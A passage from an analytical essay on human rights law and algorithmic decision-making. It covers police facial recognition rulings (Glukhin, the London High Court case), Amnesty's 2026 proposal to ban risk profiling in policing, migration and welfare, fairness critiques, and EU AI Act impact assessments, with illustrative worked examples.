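In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition, although Russia neither confirmed nor denied it. Glukhin had little chance of proving it, and the government offered no other explanation for how officers had found him so quickly. As in the Dutch complaint against Meta, the party that had the relevant information lost because it did not disclose it.

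The court found violations of the rights to private life and freedom of expression. It strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough but based its decision on whether the measures were necessary. The demonstration had endangered nobody, and the offence was minor. The judges called face recognition "highly intrusive" and warned that using it against peaceful protesters could discourage people from demonstrating. They required the strongest justification for using it live.

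The match was correct, so it would have counted as a success in an accuracy test. Testing the software on every group in Moscow would not have addressed Glukhin's complaint, and might even have helped the police find more protesters.

The court did not forbid the technology, though. Cocito (2024) reads the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* as ruling out the blanket use of face recognition to identify protesters unless detailed rules and safeguards prevent arbitrary decisions. A government could therefore respond by writing better rules.

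### London's new rules in court

The Metropolitan Police published such rules in September 2024. They allow live face recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in security operations at major events or important infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Each situation has its own rules on who can be on the watchlist, and a deployment is allowed only if a senior officer decides it is proportionate.

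Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that these rules still let officers put cameras in almost any busy place. The High Court dismissed their claim on April 21, 2026. It held that the rules on why and where police could use the cameras, and whom they could look for, were together clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The rules were also public, unlike the risk model in SyRI.

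In evidence for the claimants, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated that the hotspot rules made 85% of the force's area available for cameras, or 62% on a revised calculation. A hotspot is a hexagon with 200-metre sides where crime, or its growth, is in the top quarter for the local command area. The percentages are high partly because police can also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. Extending a hexagon by 300 metres in every direction makes its area about seven times as large.

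The judges refused to admit this evidence. They reasoned that a rule can cover a large area and still be clear, and that the breadth of a power is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had chosen not to argue. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) points out that this narrow framing left important questions unanswered.

The claimants suggested that police might discriminate by sending cameras disproportionately to areas with large ethnic minority communities, but they did not develop the argument or rely on the equality duty. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the court described the risk of race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". A fairness researcher would have wanted to investigate that risk, because someone who passes a camera ten times a year is about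 ten times as likely to trigger a false alert as someone who passes once, even if the software is equally accurate for both. An audit limited to the software would miss this, just as an audit of DUO's formula alone would have missed the effect of its employees' choices.

On the day of the judgment, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that the claimants were set to appeal.

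### The police case for the cameras

Live face recognition can find people whom officers would probably never spot in a crowd. The Metropolitan Police used it to scan about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, and made 962 arrests as a result. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

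The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the Home Office does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras. Other policing or a wider decline might explain some of the fall. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham who co-wrote a study of earlier police trials, said the trials had not provided clear evidence of operational benefits (Solicitor News, *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*).

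At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching court orders or notification requirements. On the Home Office's figures, all 86 were correct matches, but 79 of the stops led to no such arrest. Checking on people with these convictions may well be worthwhile. Whether that justifies stopping them at a carnival cannot be judged from the accuracy figures, because it is a question about their rights.

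### How predictable is proportionality?

The British and European judges reached opposite results on proportionality, but they had very different facts before them.

| | Bridges | Glukhin |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | A passer-by who was not on a watchlist | A protester the police were looking for |
| What happened to him | The software scanned his face and deleted the data | Police identified, arrested and prosecuted him |
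| Purpose | Finding people on a watchlist | Enforcing a rule on notice for demonstrations |
| Proportionate? | Yes | No |

Most lawyers could probably have predicted both results from this table. The cases in between are harder, such as a camera used to find wanted burglars that happens to cover the route of a demonstration, or a permanent camera. The High Court declined to consider what might follow from the Croydon installation because it would not rule on hypothetical future uses.

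Judges also have to decide how to weigh small intrusions on many people. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal considered the effect on one passer-by negligible and held that the number of other people affected in the same way did not give it more weight. Under the Metropolitan Police's own rules, however, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people. The force scanned about 3,300 faces for each arrest in the year to September 2025, a figure that matters under its rules but hardly at all under the court's approach.

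The court's approach is reasonable in that rights belong to individuals, and a trivial intrusion does not become serious for one person because it also happens to a stranger. But the court then weighs one person's loss of privacy against the safety of the whole public, which is an uneven comparison. Some harms also appear only at scale. For example, people may avoid a protest because they expect cameras to scan everyone there, even though one scan would hardly trouble them.

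Judges can disagree even when the facts are identical. In 2026 a British court found that a ban on the group Palestine Action did not strike a fair balance with freedom of expression and assembly, but five appeal judges overturned that decision (Metzer, 2026, *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action proscription*). In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled for the police in a case about a police database that recorded people's attendance at demonstrations. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against the United Kingdom on proportionality.

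Court rulings on the legal basis for face recognition can be as unpredictable as rulings on proportionality. In Bridges, the lower court and the Court of Appeal agreed about proportionality but disagreed about whether the legal basis was clear enough. A police force can calculate a false positive rate, but it cannot calculate in advance whether a court will approve, though it can improve its chances by limiting watchlists, deleting data and avoiding protests.

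### The law Britain plans to make

Parliament could settle some of this by passing the specific law on police face recognition that the government announced on November 4, 2026. The law would require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules. It would cover both the fairness tests and the legal limits that were missing in Bridges.

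The planned limit on deployment may be weak. Police would have to believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area, which is true of most busy streets in London. Bridges's lawyers argued that police should need reasonable suspicion or a real probability that the people sought might be there, but the courts did not consider this necessary.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. On November 17 he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. If the bill leaves his question to a code of practice, the officer who authorises each deployment will still have to weigh the likely arrests against the privacy of everyone who walks past.

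## Amnesty's 2026 proposal to ban risk profiling

In June 2026, Amnesty International argued in *Automating Suspicion* that risk profiling in policing, migration and social security is incompatible with human rights law, and that states should ban it. This goes further than Britain's plan to regulate police face recognition, and further than the courts that struck down SyRI and South Africa's grant checks but left governments free to build better systems.

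Amnesty uses "risk profiling" to mean assessing how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. The ban would cover machine learning models as well as fixed rules like DUO's, even if a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International's announcement, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), says that until states pass such a ban, authorities should also stop developing, producing and selling these systems.

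For the report, Amnesty surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications from more than a dozen disciplines, consulted nine academic experts, and drew on its own and others' earlier investigations. It did not investigate new individual cases.

### The argument in four premises

1. A risk profile selects people because they resemble past offenders, without concrete evidence that they have done anything wrong.
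2. Society treats groups unequally, so even neutral-looking criteria track race, disability, income and other protected grounds.
3. A difference in treatment by race or ethnicity is lawful only if the state has very weighty reasons for it.
4. States have not shown that risk profiling is effective, so they cannot show that it is necessary or that its benefits outweigh its harms.

Amnesty concludes that risk profiling in these three fields is discriminatory and that states must prohibit it.

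The claim that very weighty reasons are required is a legal one. The claims about inequality and effectiveness are mostly scientific, and a court would need evidence for them. If all four premises held for one system, a court could rule against it. A general ban is justified only if the premises hold for nearly all such systems, including ones nobody has built yet.

### Selecting people by resemblance

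Amnesty International distinguishes profiling from checks based on facts about an individual. For example, if an employer reports a different income from the one on an employee's tax return, the tax authority has good reason to query the return and need not compare the employee with anyone else. Amnesty accepts such checks, provided that authorities test whether they fall disproportionately on marginalised groups.

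Fraud detection can fall on either side of this line. A bank flags a card payment that is unusual for that cardholder, while a benefits agency is more likely to flag a household that is unusual compared with other households. Danish officials told Amnesty in 2024 that they treated an address with "far too many residents" for its size as a sign of fraud. Families with a migrant background more often live in multigenerational homes, so they are more likely to look suspicious.

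The distinction is useful, but it does not separate harmful systems from harmless ones, because inaccurate records and a poor appeals process can do as much damage as a profile. One of Amnesty's main examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly accused about 400,000 people of misreporting their income. As Amnesty describes it, the system used fixed rules to validate the income people had reported, which sounds more like a factual check than a comparison with past offenders. The South African database checks would probably fall outside the ban too.

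### Do neutral criteria always track protected grounds?

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe used missed medical appointments as one of several signs that a child might be vulnerable. Amnesty International points out that people miss appointments when they cannot pay for transport or childcare, or when they have an hourly job with inflexible shifts. Where race and income are linked, the criterion is also correlated with race. Deleting race and postcode from the data does not solve this, because a combination of criteria can reveal a person's origin even if each one is weakly related to it.

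An auditor can test for this without human rights law, using a method described in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026). The auditor first calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if it selects the same share of each. For example, one feature might raise a group's scores while another lowers them by the same amount.

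Amnesty overstates its case when it writes that profiling "inevitably" targets historically oppressed groups. DUO's score did not disadvantage students with a non-European background overall in 2019, and Amsterdam's corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, though it also wrongly flagged women more often than men. The weaker claim that almost any profile will disadvantage a group on some protected ground is very plausible, because there are so many grounds. But the law does not scrutinise all of them equally strictly.

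### How strict is the legal test?

For race and ethnicity, the European Court of Human Rights interprets the need for a justification "as strictly as possible". As in its analysis of DUO, Amnesty International concludes that neutral criteria that affect ethnic groups unequally will almost always fail this test. It adds that the Inter-American and African human rights courts have found a violation every time they tested a difference based on a suspect ground, meaning one, such as race, that is often linked to a history of discrimination.

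These records are less decisive than they look, because weak complaints seldom reach an international court. The highest Dutch benefits tribunal has allowed some searches aimed at recipients of non-Dutch origin. States also have more room to justify treating people differently by income or family situation, so the legal premise is strongest for profiles that affect ethnic groups unequally.

Wa Baile v. Switzerland (2024) supports Amnesty's view that states must actively prevent racial profiling. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Black Swiss man whom police had stopped for an identity check on his way to work. The court held that states must give officers a clear legal and administrative framework that limits what they can do. But such a framework is a form of regulation, so the case does not show that a ban is necessary.

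The legal argument is harder to apply to migration. The Dutch foreign ministry scores applications for short-stay visas on seven characteristics, including nationality. Amnesty accepts that nationality can determine whether someone qualifies for a visa, but says that using it to predict who will overstay amounts to a distinction by race. The ministry could answer that immigration law routinely treats nationalities differently. Before accepting that a distinction by nationality is also one by race, a court would probably want to know which countries raise the score and why.

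### Can anyone measure the risk of fraud?

Amnesty's most technical objection concerns measurement validity, or whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure. A bank can phone a customer and find out in minutes whether she made a payment, but fraud requires intent, so a benefits agency may need years and a court case to tell it from an honest mistake. Agencies therefore train their models on something easier to record. For example, the Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefits learned from past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect, and the authority treated resemblance to the incorrect ones as a warning of fraud.

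To see what this can do, let f be the share of a group that commits fraud, m the share that makes honest mistakes, and d the chance that the agency discovers either. Then

recorded rate = d × (f + m).

Here are two invented groups that commit fraud equally often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Honest mistakes (m) | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of discovery (d) | 60% | 30% |
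| Recorded rate | 3% | 0.9% |

A model trained on these records would learn that group A is more than three times as risky. A bias audit that assumed the records were accurate would not reveal the mistake. Crime prediction has a similar problem, because developers use new arrests as a measure of new offences, and police arrest some groups more readily than others.

Amnesty International concludes that a person's propensity to commit fraud or crime cannot be measured, but its objection supports a narrower conclusion. An agency could predict overpayments whatever their cause, and thoroughly check a random sample to estimate how many it usually misses. Recovering overpayments is a legitimate aim, though the agency would then have no basis for treating a high score as a sign of dishonesty. Some violations are also easier to observe than others. For example, whether a student lives at her registered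 address is a question of fact, even if DUO's inspectors sometimes got it wrong.

### Have states shown that profiling works?

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model with 315 inputs to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The city's evaluation found the model only slightly better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, one of four researchers who asked in 2022 what a human rights inquiry would add to fairness methods, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing".

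Amnesty International says it knows of no public evaluation showing that a welfare fraud system has high predictive performance. Few public evaluations exist, so this does not prove that no system works. In court, however, missing evidence can count against the state, as it did in the SyRI case.

Amnesty also cites a 2020 study in which hundreds of researchers used 15 years of data to try to predict six outcomes in families' lives, such as eviction. None of their models was accurate. This is weaker evidence about benefit checks, because predicting an eviction is a different task from finding an error in an existing claim. Amnesty replies that both tasks infer something about one person from other people who seem similar. That is true, but one task could still be much easier than the other.

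The report goes too far when it claims that a simple correlation "says nothing meaningful" about how likely people are to break a law. Amnesty's example is ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together because both depend on hot weather. Banning ice cream would not prevent drownings, but a beach manager could sensibly use ice cream sales to decide how many lifeguards to call in. Similarly, a criterion can help an agency find violations even if it does not cause them. But the link may disappear when circumstances change, as the link between distance and misuse seemed to do among DUO's students. Elsewhere in the report, Amnesty itself says that correlations are not meaningless and that not every policy needs proof of causation.

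Amnesty argues more convincingly that beating random selection does not make a profile effective. It wants governments to define their aims, explain how predictions will help achieve them, and show that the predictions do help. This makes good sense for policing, where more arrests may not mean less crime. In a benefits system, accurate predictions are more closely tied to the agency's aim, since recovering an overpayment already achieves part of it.

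### Fairness researchers make many of the same criticisms

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticised their field's reliance on abstraction, the practice of hiding details to make a problem manageable. They argued that it can make technical fixes for unfairness ineffective or inaccurate, because the hidden details include the social setting. Carey and Wu list the five traps the paper identified. The framing trap is failing to model the whole system, for instance when an auditor examines DUO's formula but not the employees who chose from its list. The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for. Selbst and colleagues recommended that designers pay more attention to process and include people and institutions in what they model.

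Philosophers and computer scientists have also questioned the foundations of fairness methods. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, observe that justice has no natural formulation in a purely predictive framework. Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, discusses the charge that fairness methods are unsuitable where injustice is structural, meaning that institutions and social conditions produce it even if no one intends it.

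In *Rethinking Fairness*, Weinberg (2022) surveyed 58 works of this criticism from 2015 to 2021 and sorted their arguments into nine themes. These included how developers formulate problems, whether companies use fairness research to avoid regulation, and whether affected people have any say. In one of these works, Ben Green and Lily Hu argued that comparing error rates does not address whether a tool's basic purpose is just.

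The survey also describes an older dispute that resembles the one over risk profiling. When American civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers sorting people by risk, the industry presented fairness as a technical matter. The debate shifted from whether insurers should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate.

Among these critics, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, comes closest to Amnesty's position. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes decisions, including its officials and appeals, so looking for it in an algorithm's statistics is a category error. He adds that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still need to justify detaining people for crimes they might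 commit in future.

Narayanan also shares Amnesty's concern about validity. Companies that sell hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One video tool gave a candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could pass a bias audit if it failed to predict job performance equally for everyone.

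He even describes an attempt to measure proportionality. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them before trial. This is a reason to refuse a tool altogether, and it comes from a survey rather than human rights law.

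In recent work that builds on this criticism, Ferrara calls for a structural approach, which studies how people are connected through networks and rankings. For example, a navigation app might hurt shops in one neighbourhood by sending nearly all foot traffic past those in another. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, want to base algorithmic ethics on repair and redress instead of fairness.

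### What the rights argument adds

Amnesty International argues that fairness methods can at best spread the harms of profiling more evenly, and that states cannot rely on them alone to make a profile lawful. Many critics in the field would agree. Amnesty does not oppose these methods "as a matter of principle or in all situations".

Human rights law adds a threshold for judging the evidence. A fairness researcher can report that a profile selects one ethnic group three times as often as another and argue that this is wrong. Under the European Convention, such a difference is unlawful unless the state proves that it has very weighty reasons for it, so a claimant does not have to show that a secret model is useless. If the state cannot justify the difference, a court can stop it from using the model, whereas an auditor can only recommend this.

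Narayanan would leave more to politics. He discusses Amazon's free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the neighbourhoods Amazon chose for it. He thinks democratic debate should settle how much of such a gap a company must correct, and that scholars who want a different answer need to persuade the public. A right gives a minority some protection even when the public is unpersuaded. But Amnesty's ban would need legislation, so its supporters would still have to win the political argument.

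The burden of proof also most naturally supports a weaker rule than a ban, under which each profile is unlawful until the state justifies it. Amnesty's best reason for going further is practical. People seldom know that a profile selected them, court cases take years, and governments have repeatedly used profiles without good evidence. With a general ban, claimants would not have to prove the same points again for every new system. But a state with good evidence for a profile would have no chance to present it.

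### Human judgement is biased too

If an agency switches off its model, employees may go back to choosing whom to check, and they can discriminate too. Amsterdam's own tests found bias in its caseworkers. Narayanan acknowledges that bias is easier to measure in one centralised system than in many scattered human decisions. He also cites research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' bail decisions with machine predictions. In one simulation, following the predictions could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either gain could have been achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

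Gains found in simulations may not appear when real officials use risk scores. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did. Bail is also a special case, because a judge must detain or release every defendant, while a benefits agency doesn't have to single anyone out.

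Amnesty defines profiling to include an individual official's undocumented judgement, and says the same human rights problems arise without automation. However, its proposed ban applies to systems, so a prejudiced caseworker could carry on as before unless the state also required concrete grounds for suspicion. This is a strong objection to replacing a model with unguided discretion, but a weaker one to replacing it with factual and random checks.

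### Random checks compared with targeted ones

Random selection would remain legal under the ban because it does not involve estimating how likely anyone is to break a rule. It also avoids much of what Amnesty International objects to in profiling, since it does not mark out any group as suspect or create a feedback loop in which an agency finds more violations in a group because it checks that group more. But Amnesty objects to judging a profile's effectiveness by comparing it with random selection, and to building profiles on random samples that are treated as the truth about who breaks the rules.

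The usual reply is that random checks burden more innocent people when violations are rare, as DUO's figures illustrated. Suppose 100,000 people receive a benefit, 20,000 of them belong to a minority, and 3% of each group break the rules. The agency wants to find 300 violations. The hit rates of the two profiles, meaning the share of checks that find a violation, are assumptions. Suppose also that each profile sends half its checks to the minority and is equally accurate in both groups.

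| | Random | Weak profile | Good profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 3% | 4% (assumed) | 12% (assumed) |
| Checks needed | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Innocent people checked | 9,700 | 7,200 | 2,200 |
| Of those, in the minority | 1,940 | 3,600 | 1,100 |
| Innocent minority members checked | 10% | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| Other innocent people checked | 10% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The good profile spares 7,500 innocent people a check. Even innocent members of the minority are less likely to be checked than under random selection, although they are four times as likely to be checked as other innocent people. The weak profile also reduces the total number of innocent people checked, but it nearly doubles the number from the minority.

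A simple formula gives the point at which a profile starts to help the group it targets. Let v be the violation rate, r the group's share of recipients, s its share of the checks, and h the profile's hit rate. Innocent members of the group face fewer checks than under random selection if

h/(1 − h) > (s/r) × v/(1 − v).

In this example, the profile needs a hit rate above 7.2%. A profile that barely beats random selection, as Rotterdam's did, would fail the test if it sent a clearly disproportionate share of checks to one group.

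Random checks burden many more innocent people than the good profile only if the agency insists on finding the same number of violations. Suppose instead that it has enough inspectors for 2,500 checks and carries out all of them. Random selection would then find 75 violations instead of 300, and 2,425 innocent people would face a check, only 225 more than with the good profile. Of the innocent people checked, 485 would belong to the minority, compared with 1,100 under the profile.

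Amnesty would object to settling the matter this way because it believes that weighing higher detection rates against unequal treatment is incompatible with the values behind non-discrimination law. But a court that asks whether a less discriminatory method could achieve the same aim needs some of these numbers. They would also help it decide whether detecting 225 more violations justifies 615 more needless checks on a minority.

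### What a ban would give up

A ban would also prevent governments from using tools that might improve. Amnesty International answers that more data or better technology cannot remove biases that come from society. Amsterdam's experience gives this some support, since the city worked carefully on its model for years and still could not control the bias. But the call to stop development as well as use seems excessive. A city can test a model on old cases without affecting anyone's benefits, and that is one of the easier ways to find out that it does not work.

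The harm from giving up profiling also varies between the three fields. The public loses money when a benefits agency misses a violation, whereas somebody may die when police underestimate a violent man. Amnesty's review of harmful systems cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of gender violence. Estimating whether a man will attack his former partner again fits Amnesty's definition of risk profiling, so a ban in law enforcement would seem to cover it.

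Police could still act on concrete evidence, such as earlier threats, but they could not use a score that compared her case with others. The woman has rights too, including the right to life, which the state must protect. A ban on profiling for welfare fraud is easier to defend, because the state would mainly give up money and could still use factual and random checks.

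## Fundamental rights impact assessments: turning the inquiry into a method

Amnesty's ban would remove the need to judge each risk profile separately. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead allows most high-risk systems, but some organisations will have to examine the likely effects on people's rights before they start using one. The Act calls this a fundamental rights impact assessment. It covers many of the same questions as a court case, but the organisation answers them itself, while it can still change its plans.

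### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the organisation that uses a system, known as the deployer, to carry out the assessment. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to any company that uses AI to score people's credit or set prices for life and health insurance. The system's use must also be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes hiring, education, public benefits, policing and asylum. So a public hospital that uses a model to shortlist job applicants will have to assess it, but a supermarket using the same model will not.

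FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists what the assessment must contain:

- how the organisation will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

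The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but it does not need the regulator's approval. A summary also goes into a public EU database, except for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control.

The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, amendments known as the AI Omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the duty to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if it doesn't. A benefits agency that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without an assessment.

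Some systems will not need an assessment at all. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a formula written by officials, like DUO's, may not count as AI. A developer can also decide that its system is not high-risk because the system performs only a preparatory task. FRA wants regulators to interpret this exception narrowly. Its example is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help determine where he comes from. A wrong result could damage his claim, even though the analysis may look like preparation.

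### The steps of an assessment

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must produce a template, but in late 2025 the Commission was still preparing guidelines that would include one, according to a document published by the Council of the EU. Other bodies, including the Dutch government and the Catalan Data Protection Authority, have moved faster. FRA has also published a short four-step method.

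1. Describe the system, its purpose, its data and the human oversight.
2. Identify the people it is likely to affect, particularly vulnerable groups.
3. For each right, consider what could go wrong, choose measures to prevent or reduce the harm, and judge how severe and likely the remaining harm is. Every assessment should cover privacy and data protection, equality, and the right to an effective remedy, then any other rights relevant to the system.
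4. Decide whether the interference is necessary and whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, compared with alternatives that may not involve AI.

The Council of Europe's broader method, HUDERIA, also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA methodology* lists the method's four elements: analysing the context, engaging with stakeholders, assessing risks and impacts, and planning measures to reduce them. Assessors must repeat the work as circumstances and technology change, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact*.

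HUDERIA is non-binding guidance. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* reports that the Committee of Ministers approved the method in February 2025 and supporting materials called COBRA a year later. COBRA turns the analysis of context into structured questions, as the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) explains.

HUDERIA uses four established criteria for human rights risks: scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale is how serious the harm is for each person, scope is how many people it affects, and reversibility is whether they can get back what they lost. The first three determine how severe the harm is.

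### Assessing a hiring model

Suppose a public hospital wants to use a model to choose which 280 of 1,000 job applicants to interview. The hospital tests the model on past applications and finds that it gives lower scores to people who have worked abroad. The hospital then retrains the model without that information and tests it again.

| | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
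| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified | 400 | 100 |
| Shortlisted by the first model | 240 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| Qualified applicants it shortlisted | 200 (50%) | 30 (30%) |
| Shortlisted by the second model | 232 (29%) | 48 (24%) |
| Qualified applicants it shortlisted | 196 (49%) | 42 (42%) |

The assessors then list the rights at stake and rate the severity and likelihood of each harm from 1 to 4. They multiply the two ratings, choose a measure to reduce the harm, and rate it again. The 1-to-4 scale is only an illustration, because FRA's method does not prescribe one.

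| Right and possible harm | Before | Measure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality: the model rejects qualified minority applicants more often | 3 × 4 = 12 | Retrain the model | 3 × 2 = 6 or 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Data protection: the hospital keeps applications for too long | 2 × 3 = 6 | Delete them after six months | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Effective remedy: applicants do not know about the model and cannot challenge it | 3 × 4 = 12 | Tell them and offer a human review | 3 × 2 = 6 |
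| Right to work: good candidates are shut out by a crude measure of merit | 3 × 2 = 6 | Have staff read a random sample of rejected applications | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Fairness metrics help with the first row. They show that the original model shortlisted 20 fewer qualified minority applicants than it would have at the majority's rate, and that retraining reduced this shortfall to seven. The ratio of selection rates rose from 67% to 83%, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. One assessor might therefore lower the likelihood to 2, while another might leave it at 3 because of the remaining shortfall.

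The metrics depend on an earlier judgement about who is qualified. He and colleagues note that hiring platforms need transparent criteria for that judgement before they can compare true positive rates. The hospital would also have to justify the remaining gap, whatever number it wrote in the table.

If the manager who makes the final decision sees only the 280 shortlisted applications, she can't reverse the model's rejections. Her review is then no safeguard for the rejected applicants, even if the assessment lists it as one. FRA found that organisations relied heavily on human oversight and warned that it cannot be the only safeguard.

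The last step is to assess necessity and proportionality. Suppose the hospital's staff, reading the applications themselves, would also have found about 238 qualified people. The model would then save time without improving the choice, and the hospital would have to decide whether that benefit justified the risks. It could not decide this from the scores, which do not measure the benefit or compare the model with the staff.

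### Which rights organisations think about

For its report, FRA carried out 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, 26 with developers and users of AI and 12 with experts. The AI systems were in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the developers or users assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and risks to the business.

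| Field | Developers and users | What they mentioned | A relevant right they did not mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 6 | All mentioned bias or data protection, and 5 mentioned remedies | Liberty |
| Education | 5 | All mentioned bias, and 4 mentioned privacy or data protection | Education |
| Employment | 4 | Mainly bias | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
| Law enforcement | 3 | 1 mentioned bias, and 2 saw no particular risks | Presumption of innocence |
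| Public benefits | 8 | 5 mentioned bias, and 5 mentioned privacy or data protection | Social security and social assistance |

The sample is small and unrepresentative, and the interviews took place before organisations had guidance on the Act. Some interviewees recognised further risks when prompted, which suggests that a template listing the relevant rights would help. One expert's organisation uses a list of 50 rights and begins by excluding those that do not apply. This saves time, but a school that has not considered how a reading test could affect the right to education might exclude that right.

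Awareness of a risk did not always lead to action. One company had measured bias by sex and age in the hiring system it used, but introduced no new measures or policies as a result. Two audits of a system for assessing prisoners found no bias related to the variables it used, but an expert told FRA that the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. FRA does not settle the disagreement, but if ethnicity was not one of the variables, the audits could easily have missed such a pattern.

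A template does not supply expertise either. FRA cites a 2024 pilot of the Dutch template in which some participating government organisations lacked the knowledge to carry out the process.

### Would two assessors reach the same result?

FRA's interviews give some reason for doubt, because people disagreed before anyone had to score anything. People who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk, and therefore about whether the Act's main obligations applied. One expert said the police had not assessed software that estimates whether a complaint to them is false, because they believed it did not process personal data. Another expert thought that it did.

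They do not show how much trained assessors with a good template would differ. An organisation could find out by giving two teams the same documents and comparing their ratings, but the percentage of matching ratings can mislead. Suppose each team reviews 50 rights and marks five as seriously at risk, but only one right is marked by both. The teams agree on 42 of the 50 rights, or 84%, mostly because both left 41 unmarked. If each had picked five at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average.

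A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here it is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A low value would be a good reason to have the two teams discuss their lists before the hospital relied on either one. It would not prove that both assessments were useless, since each team might have found a real problem that the other missed.

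### Can different harms share one scale?

The numbers in a scoring table look more precise than they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a leak of applicants' health records has a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 1, giving a score of 4. Keeping applications too long has a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 3, so it scores 6 and appears more urgent. If the hospital had labelled its four severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, the same judgments about both harms would have given the leak a score of 8 and ranked it first.

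Adding up the scores is worse. In the hiring example, the scores for the four harms total 36 before the hospital takes any measures. If it took every measure except retraining the model, the total would fall by more than a third, to 23, but the model would still reject qualified minority applicants as often as before.

FRA's method avoids that by treating each right separately and leaving the overall decision to the end. The hospital still has to compare the rights at that point. For example, it may need data on applicants' ethnicity to test for bias, but the 2026 amendments allow it to use such data only where strictly necessary. Collecting less of this data would give everyone more privacy but could leave some applicants less protected from discrimination. A written argument about that choice is easier to challenge than a comparison of two scores, such as a 6 and a 9, though two people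 could still disagree with it.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

A recital to the Act recommends involving stakeholders, but consultation is not among the six things Article 27 requires. *Proposing PaFRIA* responds with a participatory process for the assessment. HUDERIA also includes stakeholder engagement, and FRA recommends consulting representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

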